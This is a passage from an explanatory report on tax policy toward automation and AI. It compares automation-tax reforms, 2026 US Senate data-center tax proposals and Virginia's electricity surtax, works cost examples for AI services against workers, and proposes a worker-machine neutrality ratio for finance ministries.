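| Automation tax of 10.15% only | +1.14% | +1.93 points | −0.10% |
| Automation tax of 12.9%, capital tax cut to 8.39% | +1.59% | +2.44 points | +0.16% |
| Automation tax of 13.07%, labor tax cut to 24.89% | +1.96% | +2.54 points | +0.20% |

Of the reforms compared, the best taxes raise employment the most but the labor share the least. They make machines more expensive even in tasks that firms will automate anyway, so firms spend a larger share of their costs on machines in those tasks. An automation tax affects only tasks where machines and workers cost about the same. This is also why Acemoglu and colleagues would combine an automation tax with a lower capital tax if the government could not cut taxes on labor.

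In the model, US capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1.01%, at a cost of $162,851 per job. Cutting labor taxes by the same total amount would have raised employment by 3.56%, at $45,954 per job. Garrett and colleagues estimated that bonus depreciation cost $53,000 per job, much less than the model's figure for capital tax cuts, but their estimate may include jobs that moved between counties.

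For the average person, moving to the best taxes would be worth the same as a 0.38% increase in consumption. The gain is small because many of the people who take jobs give up time they also value. The model treats everyone as one household, so it can't show who would lose.

The results also depend on how readily people supply capital. If k were 2 instead of 0.65, with m unchanged, the best capital tax would be about 11%, close to the actual rate in the 2010s. Many economic theories assume an even stronger response. Acemoglu and colleagues take their value from studies of how wealthy people responded to wealth taxes, and they find that the US system was still biased against labor with k at 1. When they assumed that problems in capital markets were as large as those in the labor market, the gains in employment and welfare fell by about half.

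### Two US proposals on data centers

A bill backed by two senators would deny bonus depreciation, a tax break for investment, to property in any data center that uses at least 20% of its capacity for AI. Data centers with one of the top two green building ratings would be exempt. Mark Warner introduced the bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, on 21 July 2026, according to the U.S. Senate record. It would also require large data centers to report their water and electricity use. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) presents the bill as a response to local concerns about power, water and noise, so slowing automation is not its main purpose.

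Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that Warner's bill would shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run and raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion after accounting for the smaller economy. Before that adjustment, annual revenue would fall from $6.9 billion in 2027 to a loss of $1.1 billion by 2036, because data center owners would deduct the same costs later. The ten-year total could range from $17.5 billion to $46.5 billion, depending partly on how many data centers pass the 20% mark. The bill does not explain how to measure that share.

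Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would go further. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by the committee's Democratic staff, would deny new data centers bonus depreciation and tax breaks for investing in poor areas and through real estate trusts. It would also tax operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate". Small local operators would be exempt, and most others would pay less on equipment from before 2024.

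Many technology companies run data centers for their own use, and these centers have no receipts to tax. The staff would therefore estimate a minimum taxable amount from each center's costs plus a profit margin. This rule might apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets, and to centers that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data center services.

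A tax on receipts can take a large part of profit. If a company keeps $10 of every $100 in receipts as profit, a 4% tax takes 40% of that profit. If it keeps only $2, the tax is twice its profit. Lautz and colleagues also object that firms pay such a tax at each stage of production, so it can build up in the final price.

Neither proposal is law. Warner's bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027. Wyden's plan is a discussion draft, which he released on 23 October alongside a separate bill to expand unemployment insurance and support people who retrain after losing their jobs to AI. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) also lists research credits among the tax breaks that data centers would lose, and says the new tax would fund help for workers.

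Both proposals would make taxes less neutral among investments. Roundtable Weekly, a real estate industry newsletter, points out that under Wyden's plan data center owners would have to deduct their costs more slowly than other investors. The committee staff reply that companies are building so many data centers that they don't need the incentive. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) adds that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. But if companies would build the same data centers without the tax break, ending it would raise money without slowing AI or protecting jobs.

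Virginia kept its tax exemptions for data center equipment and added a surtax on the electricity that data centers use, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026). The surtax charges data centers for costs they impose on others while leaving their equipment untaxed. If it roughly matches those costs, this approach fits neutrality among investments better than either Senate proposal does.

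### AI bought as a service

Firms deduct fees for AI services immediately, as they do wages. Slower tax depreciation of a data center therefore directly affects only its owner. It reaches the owner's customers through prices.

Suppose an AI service does the worker's job for $51,750 a year, and half of that fee covers the provider's servers. If the government requires all firms to deduct the cost of equipment as it wears out, the yearly cost of the $225,000 machine rises to $56,535. That is more than the worker's $53,825, so a firm that would have bought the machine keeps the worker. The same rule raises the yearly cost of servers by only about 6%. Even if the provider passes on the whole increase, the fee rises to about $53,320, which is still less than the worker costs, so the firm would still save money by replacing the worker with the AI service.

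Warner's bill would have a smaller effect. If data center owners had to spread their deductions evenly over five years, the fee would rise by about $950. Wyden's plan could change the choice in this example, because a 3% tax on the whole fee would add about $1,550 more and bring the total to roughly $54,250.

These figures assume that competition keeps the fee close to the provider's cost. If a monopolist sets the fee just below the cost of the worker, slower depreciation reduces its profit but doesn't change the customer's choice. The payroll tax lets the monopolist charge up to $53,825 instead of $50,000.

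For AI services, then, the payroll tax is the main remaining tax difference that affects the customer's decision. A government could offset it by taxing the fee, for example with the cloud computing tax on Ramzanali's list. A 7.65% tax would raise the fee to about $55,700, and the firm would make the same choice as it would without taxes. But a firm that bought the same service to help its workers would also pay the tax.

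### AI from abroad

A country that imports AI can't change the depreciation rules in the provider's country. Expensing in the US may lower the price of AI for customers everywhere, and slower deductions in a customer's own country don't affect a data center abroad.

Employers' social contributions matter much more in France. They make up 26.7% of labor costs there, so an employee with a $50,000 salary costs about $68,200, unless wages have adjusted. An imported AI service at $51,750 is far cheaper, and no change in French depreciation rules would close that gap.

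Lautz and colleagues warn that the US proposals could push data centers abroad because neither covers foreign ones. The committee staff leave the treatment of foreign data centers open, but they suggest that the US lead in advanced data centers and non-tax barriers may limit the problem. A tax on payments to foreign providers would cover imported AI, but it would favor domestic providers unless they paid an equal tax.

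### Poorer countries

In most developing countries, neutrality would require faster deductions for software and computers, because current rules tax these assets more heavily than buildings. If the profit tax is 25% and a firm must deduct the $225,000 machine over ten years, the machine costs about $56,500 a year, roughly $4,750 more than without taxes. A worker in an informal job, for whom nobody pays payroll tax, still costs $50,000, so taxes favor hiring the worker.

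Slow deductions also favor foreign AI providers. A local firm that buys its own servers must deduct their cost over several years, but it can deduct the fee for an imported AI service immediately. A country may therefore discourage investment in its own computing without slowing automation much.

Faster deductions would remove this bias, but they would postpone tax payments in countries that rely heavily on corporate tax and expose workers with little protection to automation. According to Brollo and colleagues, almost half of unemployed workers in advanced economies receive unemployment benefits, while programs in most poorer countries cover very few. They find that countries able to expand income support and training quickly can reduce the harm from automation considerably. A finance ministry that speeds up deductions would do well to expand that support at the same time.

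### A test for finance ministries

A finance ministry could measure neutrality between workers and machines with one ratio. It would divide the worker's cost with taxes by the worker's cost without them, do the same for the machine, and divide the worker's result by the machine's. A ratio above 1 means taxes favor the machine.

In the example, the ratio is 1.08 with expensing and 1.10 if the firm also deducts interest. It falls to 0.99 when deductions match wear. If wages have absorbed the payroll tax, expensing gives exactly 1. To calculate the ratio for a real economy, the ministry would need to answer these questions:

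| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Which jobs are close to the margin? | Pay by occupation; prices, output and running costs of machines and AI services |
| Who bears payroll taxes? | Wages and hiring at firms before and after past tax changes; number of workers near the minimum wage |
| How do taxes change the cost of machines? | Deduction rules, rates at which assets lose value, interest rates, inflation, use of debt, and taxes that owners and lenders actually pay |
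| How do firms obtain AI? | Spending on equipment, software and subscriptions, with imports listed separately |
| How far do providers pass on taxes? | AI prices before and after tax changes; providers' costs and market shares |

The ministry should also compare marginal effective tax rates across assets, since the ratio can be 1 even when different investments are taxed unequally. Because Georgieva warns only against "excessively" favoring or impeding automation, the ministry would have to decide how far from 1 the ratio can be before the law should change. It should first gather evidence on who bears payroll taxes, because in the US example that alone determines whether expensing is neutral or leads the firm to replace its worker.
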